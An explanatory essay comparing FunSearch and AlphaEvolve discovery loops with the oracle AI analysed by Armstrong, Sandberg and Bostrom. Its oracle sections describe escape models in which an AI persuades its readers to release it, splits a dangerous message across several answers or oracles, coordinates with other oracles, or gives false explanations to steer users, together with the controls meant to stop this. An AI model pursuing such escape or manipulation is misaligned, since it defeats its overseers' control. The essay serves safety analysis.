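# Frozen language models in evolutionary discovery loops compared with goal-directed oracle AI

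## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind systems that search for computer programs. Each runs a discovery loop in which a language model proposes candidate programs, an automatic procedure runs and scores them, and the high-scoring programs go back into the material from which the model makes its next proposals. Such loops have found mathematical objects and algorithms that no person had found before. The language model does not change while the loop runs, so it is not obvious which part of the loop does the searching. It is also unclear how much to fear such a system. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed a different answer-giving machine, the oracle, an AI meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. They warned that an oracle might have its own goals and pursue them through its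 answers. Whether a discovery loop deserves the same worry depends on which part of it does the searching and whether that part pursues any goals.

### Language models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights. As long as the weights stay the same, the same text gives the same probabilities.

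To generate text, the software around the model draws one token at random according to its probabilities for the next token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, can produce many different continuations of the same starting text because each draw is random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. If the model's raw score for a token is z, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, while a lower T concentrates them on the most likely tokens and a higher T spreads them out.

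That starting text is the prompt. A language model without extra machinery keeps no memory between requests, so information about earlier attempts can reach it only through the prompt.

The weights come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the tokens that came next get higher probabilities. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. A basic discovery loop also samples outputs, scores them and favours those that scored well, but it records the scores in a store of programs and leaves the weights unchanged.

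The loop's generator is the language model that proposes candidates. A generator is frozen if its weights do not change while the loop runs, even though they changed during earlier training. FunSearch's generator was Codey, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family that Google had trained on a large body of code before FunSearch used it.

### The cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch in the journal Nature as a method for problems where checking an answer is easy and finding one is hard. Their showpiece is the cap set problem. Take all lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their three digits are either all equal or all different. So 10, 11 and 12 form a line: the first digits agree and the second digits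 are all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. (Mathematicians state the same condition as arithmetic: no three vectors in the set may add up to zero when one counts modulo 3.)

With two digits there are nine lists, and the largest cap set has four members, for instance 11, 12, 21 and 22. The problem quickly gets harder with more digits, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, which have far too many subsets for a computer to go through. Checking a proposed set is easy, though. Any two lists have exactly one third list that would complete a line, so the computer goes through the pairs and checks whether that third list is in the set. A set of 512 lists has only 130,816 pairs.

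### One cycle of FunSearch

A run starts from a file that a person writes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues print the one for cap sets, which contains an evaluator and a skeleton. The evaluator automatically runs a candidate program and returns its score, which is the number of lists in the set the program builds. If that set is not a valid cap set, it gets no score. The skeleton is a function called `solve` that builds the set greedily. It uses another function, `priority`, to give every list a number, then goes through the lists from the highest number to the lowest, adding each one that does not complete a line with two lists already in the set. The loop rewrites only `priority`, which is a few lines long, and leaves the skeleton as the person wrote it.

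The first version of `priority` returns 0.0 for every list, so the lists stay in the order the code enumerates them. If that is counting order, the greedy method ends with exactly the 2^n lists that never use one particular digit of the three. In two dimensions that gives four lists, which is the best possible. It gives 64 in six dimensions, where the maximum is 112, and 256 in eight. The search therefore starts from a program that runs without errors but leaves a lot of room for improvement.

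FunSearch then begins each cycle by building a prompt from two programs in the program database, the store of scored programs. It puts the lower-scoring program first, renamed `priority_v0`, and the higher-scoring one second, renamed `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2` and leaves the body empty for the generator, a language model, to complete. Since the prompt shows a first version and a better second version, a natural continuation is a third version that carries the improvement further. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one, and that more than two added little.

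When FunSearch builds a prompt, it removes every other function that comes before `priority` in the file. In the cap set file, this removes both the greedy builder and the scoring code. The prompt also leaves out the two programs' numerical scores, so the generator gets almost no information about the task beyond the two pieces of code and their order.

FunSearch's generator samples four completions from each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, according to the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues. It is a single-call generator, meaning that each completion comes from one request and the model has no tools or notes from earlier requests. Unlike FunSearch, other loops give the model tools and a memory or retrain it during the search.

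The evaluator then runs each new program, with a limit of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory for cap sets. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed the limits or produce an invalid set, so these errors by the language model use only a few seconds of computing and don't enter the database. It stores the remaining programs there with their scores. FunSearch runs 15 copies of the sampling process and around 150 evaluators in parallel, and they do not wait for one another.

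FunSearch applies selection, which means keeping or reusing some candidates rather than others because of their scores, when it draws programs for the next prompt. It groups programs that score the same on every test input into clusters, then draws a cluster with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score. This is the temperature formula from token sampling, with program scores in place of the model's raw token scores. T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as programs accumulate, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. If cap set sizes are used directly as scores, then even at T = 0.1 a cluster whose set has one more list is e to the power 10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

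Such a strict rule could easily trap the search on the descendants of one lucky early program, so FunSearch divides its database into ten populations, called islands, and searches each one separately. Every island begins with a copy of the starting program. Each prompt draws on a single island, and the new programs go back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and wipes the five worst. It restarts each of these with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

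In *QUBE*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) criticise how FunSearch chooses parent programs. They describe FunSearch as a frozen language model acting as a variation operator, the part of an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidates from old ones. When they tracked the best score among the latest 500 programs, it levelled off late in the run. They attribute this to parent selection, because a high-scoring program is not necessarily a good starting point for further improvement. Their selection rule instead favours clusters whose offspring have scored well on average, with a bonus for clusters the search has seldom tried. They report better results on several problems, including cap sets. The model's weights stayed fixed in their version too, so the gain came from the new selection rule.

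### What the runs produced

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. The results in the Nature paper took on the order of a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional search 140 times, and four of the runs (under 3 per cent) reached 512. The published set was therefore selected twice, first within its run and then when the researchers picked the best of the 140 outcomes.

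FunSearch succeeded more reliably on other problems, including finding lower bounds on the capacity C. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as C to the power n, where n is the number of digits. Researchers get lower bounds on C by building admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, and every run of FunSearch on this task beat the previous record. According to the supplement, one such experiment, with two million samples from an open model, costs about $800 to $1,400.

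Most of FunSearch's gain on the admissible sets came after people had looked at its output and narrowed the search. Its first program raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the digits in a highly symmetric way, in four groups of three, which they had not asked for. They rewrote the skeleton to search only sets with this symmetry, a much smaller space, and the new runs raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still far from settled.

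The researchers could do this because the loop returns programs. With the cap set, too, they started from the code, which checks whether digits at mirrored positions agree, and worked out by hand that the set's 512 eight-digit lists fall into four blocks of 128, each with its own rule. They would have learned little from a table of the lists alone. The resulting construction resembles the Hill cap, which mathematicians already knew from six dimensions.

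Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the language model in FunSearch makes little use of the problem's context, and they describe it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who is sceptical of the whole result, describes it similarly in the title of his 2024 review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. He treats FunSearch as a genetic algorithm, an old kind of search that copies programs with random changes and keeps the better ones, with a language model supplying the changes. He thinks the excitement is unwarranted and the contribution to mathematics not unusually great. His disagreement with the inventors is mostly about how much the discovery is worth, since they describe how FunSearch works in much the same way.

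A random change to a program usually breaks it, and designing changes that don't is laborious. A language model trained on a lot of human code proposes changes that mostly run and occasionally make sense. Experiments that remove or replace parts of the loop are needed to determine how much of the result comes from the model's proposals and how much from selection.

FunSearch suits a narrow range of problems, as its developers acknowledge. It needs a fast evaluator and a score that reflects small improvements, and it works best when a person can isolate the part of the program that matters. It is not suited to proving theorems, because a proof is either right or wrong, so the score can't show whether one failed attempt is better than another.

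### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same cycle but enlarges nearly every part of it. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of about 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve works on whole files in any programming language and can revise up to hundreds of lines. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. Because rewriting a long file in full each time would be wasteful, the generator usually returns a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement.

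AlphaEvolve generates candidates with a pair of models. In the version Novikov and colleagues describe, these were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplies most of the candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and occasionally supplies a better one. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, so it can devote more computing to testing each one. A FunSearch candidate had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use roughly 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines.

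For the generator, the biggest difference between the two systems is the prompt. FunSearch's prompt gave it two functions and their ordering. AlphaEvolve's prompt includes earlier programs with their scores on each metric, and usually the output of running them. It also contains a written description of the problem and of what the evaluator measures, and users can add equations, explanations or entire research papers.

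AlphaEvolve can also evolve part of the prompt. In what Novikov and colleagues call meta prompt evolution, the language model suggests instructions and context for future prompts, and AlphaEvolve stores these in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs. Selection then acts on the text that guides the model as well as the code it writes, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Scoring has also become more elaborate. Users can supply several metrics, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one matters. They suspect that programs that score well on different metrics tend to be built differently, so the prompts show the model more varied examples. The evaluator can run tests in stages of increasing difficulty and discard weak programs early. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's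 simplicity, but then the evaluator can make a language model's mistakes.

The database combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that groups candidates by traits and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits. When programs are grouped by length, each competes with others of similar length.

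AlphaEvolve also does not prescribe what the evolving program should do. In the cap set case, the program builds the answer directly. For many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve evolve search procedures. Each procedure receives the best construction so far and a fixed amount of time, for example 1,000 seconds, to find a better one, and its score depends on how well it does. Early in a run, the loop favours procedures that make big gains from a poor start, and later it favours procedures that refine a good construction. The loop therefore searches among programs, and each candidate program runs its own search. The generator only writes the next edit and takes part in neither search while it runs.

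Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", but the word "agent" has two relevant meanings. Software companies use it for a system that works through many steps without a person operating it, and AlphaEvolve as a whole fits that description. In the debate about oracles, the word refers more narrowly to a system that chooses its outputs for their expected effect on something it pursues. The fact that a pipeline is automated doesn't establish whether it contains an agent in this narrower sense.

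Systems similar to AlphaEvolve now exist outside Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, lists the open-source systems OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. It divides the loop into the same two parts, a generator that introduces variation and an evaluator that serves as the fitness function.

### Two results, and a use from 2026

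AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the running time of modern AI. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices by the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that reduces this to 49, and for 56 years nobody found a general method of this type that used fewer. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, for matrices of complex numbers. An earlier DeepMind project had already reached 47, but only in a number system with two elements. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications also existed, but they do not carry over to larger matrices.

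The 48-multiplication method came from a numerical optimizer that AlphaEvolve had evolved, and no language model wrote the method out directly. The starting program was a standard optimizer, which adjusts a large array of numbers until they describe a valid multiplication method. Over 15 successive changes, AlphaEvolve altered, among other things, how the optimizer sets the starting numbers, how much random noise it adds along the way and how strongly it pushes entries towards whole or half numbers. The evaluator ran each new optimizer from many random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached. It rounded the entries to whole or half numbers before checking them, so the method is exact.

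The data-centre result is more mundane and probably worth more money. Google's scheduling software has to decide which machine gets which computing job. A bad fit strands resources, because a machine that has run out of memory can take no more jobs even if half its processor is idle. This is a version of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, and FunSearch had already done well at a simpler form of it. On one simulated test with 100,000 items, its evolved rule used 0.03 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, against 3.79 per cent for the usual rule of thumb. For the real data centres, an early version of AlphaEvolve evolved a function of a few lines that ranks machines for each job. The function compares the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take with the share of its free memory, and gives the machine a lower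 score when the two shares are far apart. Novikov and colleagues tested it in a simulator on workloads not used during the search, and Google then deployed it across its whole fleet. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Engineers can read the function and see how it ranks machines, which was one reason for preferring it to a neural network trained for the same job.

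On a wider set of over 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. AlphaEvolve's developers reported these figures themselves, and mathematicians including Terence Tao advised them on how to formulate the problems. AlphaEvolve also sped up code used in training Gemini by 23 per cent on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. Gemini models are AlphaEvolve's generators, so this improvement feeds back to AlphaEvolve in a small way. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's results as a natural next step, which would make the feedback more direct. If a system did this within a run, its generator would no longer be frozen.

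By 2026 the method was being used in ordinary engineering. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* applies it to code that runs on Google's own AI chips and implements a kind of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. As before, an expert writes the instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, and the loop runs the search. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) presented a version for Google's business customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and that version left its preview stage in July 2026.

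The loop also depends on human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out how to pose their problems. Constraints that had seemed too obvious to write down turned out to matter, and the experts discovered them by running the system and examining the results. They then revised the problem and ran it again. Any account of where the search happens has to include these experts, because they were searching for an evaluator that gave high scores to solutions they would accept.

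### What changes during a run

People make their changes between runs. During a run, the record of what has worked consists of the program database and any instructions that AlphaEvolve has evolved. The generator retains nothing from earlier samples, so after a million of them it would still compute the same probabilities for the first prompt. Its proposals improve because later prompts contain better programs. The table sorts the parts of both systems accordingly, with "AlphaEvolve" marking those that FunSearch lacks.

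| Changes during a run | Does not change during a run |
|---|---|
| The programs in the database and their scores | The weights of every language model in the loop |
| The earlier programs that appear in each prompt | The template of the prompt and any background text from the user |
| The candidates that the generator produces, because the prompts differ | The choice of models and the settings for sampling, such as the temperature |
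| The best program and the best score so far | The evaluator, with its test inputs, time limits and metrics |
| The code that the user has opened to revision | The skeleton, meaning all the code around it |
| Which programs are likely to become parents, as scores come in | The formula that turns scores into chances of selection |
| Which programs live on which island, through additions and resets | The number of islands and the rule for resetting them |
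| The scores and test output shown in the prompt (AlphaEvolve) | The form in which the prompt presents them (AlphaEvolve) |
| The instructions that the model suggests for later prompts, if the user turns this on (AlphaEvolve) | The procedure that stores and selects those instructions (AlphaEvolve) |
| The best construction so far, which each new search procedure starts from (AlphaEvolve, on some problems) | The time that each search procedure gets (AlphaEvolve, on some problems) |

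## The oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind

When Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), nobody had built the kind of machine they analysed or knew how to build one. Much of the danger they discuss comes from what the oracle might be trying to achieve, so the kind of machine they assumed matters a good deal.

### A machine with a goal

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe an oracle that is at least as intelligent as a human, and they see no reason why AI should stop at that level. The oracle runs on a computer in one known place. Its operators control every channel between it and the outside world and can reset it to an earlier state. They ask it questions and it returns answers, in the simplest case as text.

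Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the oracle into an intelligence module and a utility function. The utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the oracle prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The intelligence module works out how to bring those outcomes about. The simplest version of the oracle is an agent in the narrow sense, because it predicts what each possible answer would lead to and gives the answer whose outcome has the highest number.

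Under that procedure, an oracle whose utility function rewards accuracy answers accurately only as long as this is the surest way to a high number. If the function rewards anything else, even slightly, the oracle's answers also become a means of getting that. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count it as success if builders either remove every goal beyond accurate answering or stop the oracle from pursuing whatever other goals it has.

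### How to control it

Capability control limits what the oracle can do. The simplest method is physical isolation, with no network connection and no machinery that the oracle could operate. Operators can also withhold information that the oracle could use against them, such as facts about themselves.

Motivational control shapes the oracle's goals. Builders might restrict its goal in space and time, so that nothing outside its box or after a set date counts. They might also make it indifferent to a particular event, such as its own shutdown, so that it has nothing to gain by preventing that event. Both ideas are hard to write as code, even though they are easy to state in English. One reason, which the essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that an AI's definition of "staying inside the box" can change as it learns more about the world.

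Operators can check an oracle's answer by putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate and comparing their answers, or by having another oracle examine it. Either check fails if the oracles manage to coordinate.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found their analysis discouraging overall. They recommended physical controls in every case but did not think them sufficient, and they called motivational control promising but admitted that nobody understood AI motivation well enough to use it. They still concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that acts freely in the world, because keeping a machine confined and its answers accurate is easier than making it behave well everywhere, and because many of the controls work only on a confined machine. They therefore thought research on very intelligent AI should explore oracles.

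### Where the oracle resembles a discovery loop

Some of their practical advice could almost describe FunSearch. They prefer narrow questions whose answers people can check. A cap set is an extreme case, since a short program can verify all 512 lists, so nobody has to trust whoever proposed them. They also think an oracle limited to one domain is less risky than one that covers every domain.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that operators reset the oracle after each answer and add that answer to its database. The next question then goes to the same machine with a slightly larger database. This is the closest match to FunSearch, whose frozen generator and program database work in much the same way.

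The purposes differ, though. The 2012 reset is a precaution against an oracle that might manipulate its questioners over a long conversation. FunSearch's developers had no such worry, and their generator had no memory to wipe. The match on narrow domains is also only partial. FunSearch's task is narrow, but its language model was trained on text that covers far more than that task, and AlphaEvolve's Gemini models are general-purpose.

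When Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom mention evolution, they mean evolving the AI itself. Developers might breed many candidate oracles, keep those that answer best, and vary them to make the next generation. This selection would determine what kind of AI survives, including any goals that happened to accompany good answers. A discovery loop such as FunSearch instead evolves the answers and keeps the generator frozen. Selection can still produce answers that nobody wanted, but it cannot give the generator a new goal by changing its weights.

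### The escape model

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, modelled the worry as a small Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a choice as a set of states, the actions available in each and the rewards that follow. The oracle starts just after someone has asked it a question. It can give one of the ordinary outputs o₁, …, oₙ, which end the episode, or a special output e, which leads its readers, by whatever route, to release the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward.

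Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises reward picks e. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle would try to escape and that some text could persuade people to release it, but they do not show that either is true of a real system. They make these assumptions, and treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, because a design that is safe under those conditions is also safe under milder ones. They then look for designs that remain useful.

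If operators switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating the readers or by being right, so the design is safe but worthless. The difficulty is to reward the oracle for accuracy without also rewarding it for influencing its readers.

### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Their solution is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally the draw triggers an erasure, which means that people never see the answer. An automatic system stores it until the true outcome is known, then scores it and rewards the oracle based on the score.

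Call the quantity in question F, the oracle's answer o, the score S(F, o) and the probability of an erasure p. The expected reward for giving the answer o is then

p × E[S(F, o) given an erasure] + (1 − p) × 0,

where E stands for the average over everything the oracle is unsure about. The second term covers all the cases in which somebody reads the answer, and it is zero for every possible o. If the readers are so impressed that they release the machine, they do it after the episode has closed with nothing paid. In the cases that the first term covers, nobody reads o, so it cannot persuade anyone and F takes whatever value it would have taken anyway. The answer therefore affects the reward only through its score.

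The score must also make honesty the oracle's best policy. One such score is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of F given an erasure, the expected score is −σ² − (μ − o)². The oracle cannot change σ², so its best answer is o = μ, its honest estimate of F.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to make more of them. For any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, the score can be g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g′ is the slope of g. On average, this score equals the height at μ of the line tangent to the curve at o. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so the oracle gets its highest average score by choosing o = μ.

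A made-up example shows how the motive disappears. Suppose that erasures happen once in a hundred times, the score is 100 minus the squared error, and the oracle is certain that the true figure will be 6. Answering 6 earns an expected reward of 0.01 × 100, or 1. Now suppose that answering 9 would lead readers to set the oracle free. That answer earns only 0.01 × (100 − 3²), or 0.91, because the oracle gets no reward in the 99 cases in which people read the answer, and in the remaining case the answer is scored only on its accuracy.

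The argument holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system, which still receives the answer in an erasure. Operators must also be able to settle the question without having read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

The third condition, which is easier to miss, is that operators must not respond to an erasure by putting the question to a second oracle and reading its answer, as impatient operators may want to do. If the first oracle expects this, its best estimate describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, so the estimate is no longer separated from the effects of people reading an oracle's answer. Even when everything works, the oracle predicts only what would happen if nobody read its prediction.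 That can differ from what happens when people do read it, as a small experiment on company profits in the same paper illustrates.

A discovery loop has part of this structure. FunSearch's evaluator scores each program before anyone has looked at it, and no one will look at most of the million or so programs in a run. The size of the resulting cap set does not depend on whether the code would impress anyone. However, people do use the scores to choose which programs to read, whereas in the counterfactual design no answer that earns a reward is ever read. FunSearch's frozen generator, though, receives no reward for a high score.

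### A short list of safe answers

The other design from 2017, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers drawn up by its operators, none of which could plausibly bring about a release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". An oracle in the escape model would still prefer the output e, but it couldn't give it because e isn't on the list. In the 2012 paper's terms, this is capability control, while the erasure design is motivational control.

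Operators who want richer answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. They can read every answer and act on it before they decide the reward. If the oracle has to pick which company on a list will have the best-performing shares next week, the reward can range from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. The question can also be vaguer, such as which of several research projects deserves money. A funder could support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" may be entirely subjective.

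For this design to be safe, the reward must be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Suppose instead that it maximizes its total reward over many questions, with 1 point for each correct answer and 100 for being released. Suppose also that spelling out a dangerous message takes four answers, each harmless alone. The oracle would lose at most 4 points on those answers and gain 100 afterwards, so it starts spelling out the message. With an episodic reward it never starts, because the first piece of the message may lose it the point for the current question, and the 100 points would come in a later episode, which it doesn't take into account.

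Using several oracles can create the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a ten-bit message that nobody had declared safe, and both are rewarded if it works.

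FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are far from low-bandwidth in this sense. Even one of FunSearch's short functions carries at least hundreds of bits, and AlphaEvolve's edits can be much longer. If a generator had something to gain from what it wrote, the size of its answers would offer little protection.

### An answerer without goals

Both papers start from a machine that pursues a goal and then try to contain or redirect it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to that starting point in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute's staff and the people they cited took for granted that a powerful AI would be an agent. He gave the 2012 oracle paper as an example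 and described its oracle as an "agent trapped in a box".

His alternative was tool AI, and his example was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that depends on the driver accepting the route.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well. He argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act, and nothing in the remaining program gives it a reason to deceive.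 It may still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

He also considered an oracle whose only goal is to answer helpfully. He expected the right utility function for it to be about as hard to design as one for an AI that acts freely, so he saw little advantage in such an oracle.

A discovery loop fits Karnofsky's description of a tool fairly well. It generates options, scores them and passes the best to people, who decide how to use them. Karnofsky also allowed a tool a small, fixed set of safe actions for gathering more data, and running a candidate program for 30 seconds to record its score is roughly that kind of action. His word "calculate" is the difficulty, because he says little about how the program should find good options when there are too many to list.

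Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had made this point before. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, he argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because picking good answers out of an enormous space of possible ones takes a powerful optimization process. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software optimizes all the time and still runs as a tool.

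Yudkowsky answered him at length in 2012. A later post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, summarizes part of his answer in two claims: tool AI is far from trivial to build, and it isn't obviously how general AI should or will be developed. He pointed out that even a route planner does not examine every route. For harder questions, the answer depends on the method of search as well as on the stated goal. His example was Rubik's Cube. To show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, mathematicians and programmers spent decades on new theory and code, then ran the code on a cluster of computers. A machine that outperforms people on such problems has to do its own research, and it begins to look much less like a route planner.

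He thought explaining the answer was just as troublesome. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Builders could require explanations that people understand, but the program would then choose among explanations by predicting their effect on a person's mind. If it scored that effect by how well things turned out for the user, a false explanation that led to a good result would score higher than a true one that didn't. He thought an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else was still only an English sentence, and that the danger would come from the mathematics somebody wrote to implement it.

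Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether powerful search brings an agent with it, and discovery loops are now a useful case. AlphaEvolve's best matrix result came from a search program that AlphaEvolve had itself evolved, which is a modest version of the research Yudkowsky had in mind, and no component had to model its users to produce it. Readable programs also make results easier to explain, as they did for the engineers who took over AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. This supports Karnofsky's view for problems that have a fast and exact evaluator. It is little evidence about broad questions, such as which policy a government should adopt, because nobody can write the evaluator and people would have to be persuaded by the explanation.

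Gwern argued against tool AI on different grounds. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, he expected AIs that only compute and advise to be less intelligent, less efficient and less commercially valuable than AIs that act. On this view, people would build agents even if a safe tool were possible. K. Eric Drexler (2019) was closer to Karnofsky. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that studies of superintelligence had taken their picture of a single mind with a utility function from an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead described general intelligence as a collection of AI services.

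### Scientist AI

Thirteen years after the tool AI exchange, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents, much as Gwern had expected. They proposed instead building a system called Scientist AI, which they describe as similar to the oracles of 2012 and 2017 but want to build without the goal that both designs assumed.

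Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a weight. The weight is higher if the theory makes the data likely, and it falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so a complicated theory gets as much weight as a simple one only if it explains much more. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. It keeps no record of earlier questions that could serve as the start of a plan.

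The case for Scientist AI's safety rests on how little freedom this leaves it. Given the world model, each pair of question and candidate answer has exactly one correct probability, and that probability is the only optimal solution for the training procedure. A machine that has reached this solution cannot skew an answer to influence its readers without getting the probability wrong. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer most questions in many acceptable ways, and a hidden preference could affect which one it chooses.

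Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training never quite reaches the best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the machine closer to it, which would make a larger system safer as well as more accurate. But their proposal is a research plan, and the strong guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power.

Scientist AI also uses, in effect, the idea behind the counterfactual oracle. Operators can specify in the question that the AI does not exist or has no effect, to keep a forecast from influencing the event it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke get a similar answer by rewarding the oracle for predictions that nobody reads.

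Bengio and colleagues break agency down into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so taking away one would remove most of the risk. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, so they remove its goals and limit its actions to reporting probabilities.

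They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it. A program that sorts images into cats and dogs has no goal in their sense if its training rewards it only for assigning accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its developers make mistakes about cats count double. By the same reasoning, a language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goal, but developers typically give it some goal-directedness when they train it further to follow instructions and please human raters. A discovery loop can use a frozen model of either kind.

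People could still use a model with no built-in goal to pursue goals of their own. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain aim would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back what happened. The model could stay frozen throughout, while the user's prompt would state the aim and the program sending the questions would keep the process going. Bengio and colleagues want a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for this kind of use.

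## What optimization pressure is and how to locate it

A user can run a frozen Scientist AI in a loop that moves its results towards the user's aim, much as FunSearch's loop moves results towards high scores. Finding which part of the system is responsible requires measuring how far the results have moved and testing which part moved them.

### Comparing an outcome with a baseline

Optimization pressure is how far a process shifts outcomes towards high scores, compared with the outcomes expected without it. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure for a single outcome. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline probability for each, which is its probability without any steering. If P is the total baseline probability of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(1/P) bits. If one random try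 in a million from the baseline would do at least as well, the outcome is worth about 20 bits, and each halving of that chance adds one bit.

The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Four of the 140 FunSearch runs in eight dimensions reached a cap set of 512 lists. If the baseline is a single run of FunSearch, P is 1 in 35 and the set counts as about 5 bits. If the baseline is a random choice of 512 lists, the set counts as far more, because such a choice contains about 3,400 lines on average and a cap set contains none. Both figures are correct, but the first measures only what the researchers gained by running the search 140 times, while the second also includes the language model's training, the greedy skeleton and the search itself.

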